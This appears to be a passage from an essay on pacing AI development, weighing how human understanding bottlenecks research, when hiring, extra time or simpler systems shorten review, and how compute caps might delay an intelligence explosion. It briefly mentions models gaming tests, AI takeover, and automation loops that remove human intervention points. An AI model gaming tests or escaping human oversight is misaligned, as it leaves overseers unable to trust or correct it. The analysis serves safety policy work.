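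Researchers may also have failed to build on earlier work because the field was young, or because of how it was organised. Many of them published on internet forums, where readers enjoyed new ideas and nobody had to build on old ones, as academic journals would usually have required. Even if the field's youth is to blame, the wait may not be any shorter, because new academic fields can take decades to settle down.

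Research on AI debate took seven years to go from the first proposal in 2018, to the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, to rules that partly avoid that problem in 2025. This shows that alignment researchers can build on earlier results, but each of these steps needed the one before. It's hard to say how much sooner a bigger field would have reached the 2025 rules, since few people were working on debate for much of that time.

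### Researchers who also have to understand

Soares's model assumes that capabilities research advances in the background. Ron Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) looks instead at the people doing that research, who divide their time among implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents. To study pacing, Bodkin assumes a rule that requires people to understand the research and answer for it, which gives them more work.

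Bodkin's model, which he built with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, divides progress into three steps. First, researchers try ideas in small experiments, and their judgment determines how good the experiments are. They then run the best idea at full scale, where only part of the gain carries over. Bodkin calls that part "transfer". Finally, the improvement on a test has to correspond to something people want, such as a better or more original model. He calls the degree of correspondence "validity".

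AI can learn to improve transfer fairly easily, because a full-scale run shows whether the small experiment was a good guide. Validity is harder to measure, and it may take real-world use to reveal that a model has been gaming a test. Bodkin therefore assumes that each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's judgment by 3 standard deviations for transfer, but only 0.5 for validity. If ability follows a bell curve, a gain of 3 takes someone from the middle to about the top 0.1 per cent, while a gain of 0.5 takes them only to the top 31 per cent. The model also assumes that computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year whatever happens.

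Without any pacing rule, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If validity improves as fast as transfer, the date moves to June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. One kind of judgment that is slow to learn therefore delays the result by 20 months, even though everything else goes as fast as before, much as the serial part of a program limits its overall speed under Amdahl's law.

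The 20-month gap depends heavily on the assumed figure of 0.5, but it gives an idea of how much could depend on work that nobody knows how to supervise well. A similar problem affects oversight, where a laboratory has to know whether a good score on a safety test means the model is safe.

If researchers were required to understand more, the effect on the pace of AI development would depend on what they gave up to do it. Suppose a rule takes 10 hours of each researcher's 40-hour week. If those hours come out of implementation, AI agents might make up for nearly all of them. If they come out of judging experiments, progress would slow more, though a company could replace the lost hours by hiring a third more researchers of the same quality. Hiring wouldn't make up for the delay if the rule required the head of a project to understand each result before anyone started the next experiment, because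 the project could then move only as fast as that person understood the results.

### A bottleneck worth keeping

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks slow human understanding is partly a good thing, while most people in this debate treat it as a problem to solve or work around. He was responding in September 2026 to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI had automated, which some readers took as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion.

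Narayanan expects people to hand over to AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. They would keep the "interstitial tasks" that fall between the specified ones and are essential but hard to formalise. One example would be deciding that two findings from different teams need a joint investigation. People would therefore remain a bottleneck even if AI did every specified task. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write practically all of their code but deliver only moderately faster. The Harvard data on code review fits this well.

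He thinks the bottleneck also helps people stay in control. They needn't approve every step, as long as the process has enough points where someone can inspect it and intervene, and companies invest in human understanding. Under those conditions, more capable AI needn't be bad for safety. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

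A company has an incentive to remove a bottleneck once it can. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines AI research as fully automated if progress on the relevant tests would slow by less than 25 per cent were the leading company to fire all its technical staff. People could still be a bottleneck at that point, in the sense that the company would progress faster with them. But a company short of money or behind a rival might decide that it could manage without them, and removing them would also remove the points at which they could intervene.

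The bottleneck could become optional within about a year if the forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is right. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that 2027 will probably bring AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. This doesn't quite contradict Narayanan, because it compares AI alone with people alone, and people working with AI might still do better than either.

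People can also hold up a process without understanding it. A manager who has to sign a form before each training run is a bottleneck but may be a very poor safeguard.

Narayanan concedes much of this. He says the balance could break under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, and thinks regulators should target this loop rather than computing power or superintelligence. So he expects the bottleneck to last unless somebody deliberately closes the loop, which regulators may have to prevent. If he is right about the interstitial tasks, such a law would burden companies little at first, because they would need the people anyway. As AI got better at those tasks, the law would burden companies more, and they would be more tempted to evade it.

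### More staff, more time or simpler systems

A laboratory that can't understand its models quickly enough can hire more people, take more time, or build systems that are easier to understand. The best choice depends largely on how much of the work is serial.

In the first invented example, ten people need three weeks for the serial part and six for the tests. Doubling the staff would save three weeks, while a design that halved the serial part would save a week and a half. With twenty people, the serial part and the tests take three weeks each, so the two options save the same amount. With forty, halving the serial part saves twice as much as doubling the staff. In general, if s is the serial share, doubling the staff saves more time until the team has (1 − s)/s people.

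| Serial share | Team size at which the two options are equal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

These figures don't include the extra work of coordinating more people, so hiring will usually stop being the better option somewhat sooner. They also leave out price, and although ten more testers would cost ten salaries, nobody knows what it would cost to make a model half as hard to understand.

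If the serial share is only 1 or 2 per cent, most laboratories should simply hire more people. Skilled people may be hard to find, but a company can move some from other work. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Stanislav Krym, 2026), RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as well as delaying its next model.

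Extra time helps however much of the work is serial, because a review with too few people also takes longer. It becomes essential when the serial part takes longer than the gap between models and nobody knows how to shorten it. Soares's model describes this situation, and Amodei's and Pachocki's proposals to slow development make the most sense here. Getting enough time is difficult. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing power would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, if the cap began in January 2027. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

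A year would be plenty for reviewing even the new design in the invented example, but one of Soares's long pieces of work would take 25 years. People who disagree about how long to slow AI development may therefore have different tasks in mind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China because the US lead is much shorter than that.

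Larsen and Dean's plan would also free some resources for safety. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 per cent of a company's computing power to 19 per cent, while other research, including safety work, rises from 4 per cent to 11 per cent. Nearly three times the computing power could let reviewers run many more tests at once, but it would be less help to a researcher who was stuck on what the results meant.

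Simpler systems help most when a large share of the work of understanding them is serial, as with a new design that takes weeks to understand. A laboratory could change one major thing at a time, keep the model's reasoning in readable language, or divide a group of agents into parts that communicate only through messages people can read. These choices shorten the serial work and let people divide some of it among themselves, which raises the ceiling that Trammell describes. Soares's army of researchers would need systems like these to study.

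A laboratory that chooses the easiest design to understand may get a weaker model, since that design is unlikely to be the one that scores best. The laboratory also has to choose before training, when it doesn't yet know which behaviour it will need to explain.
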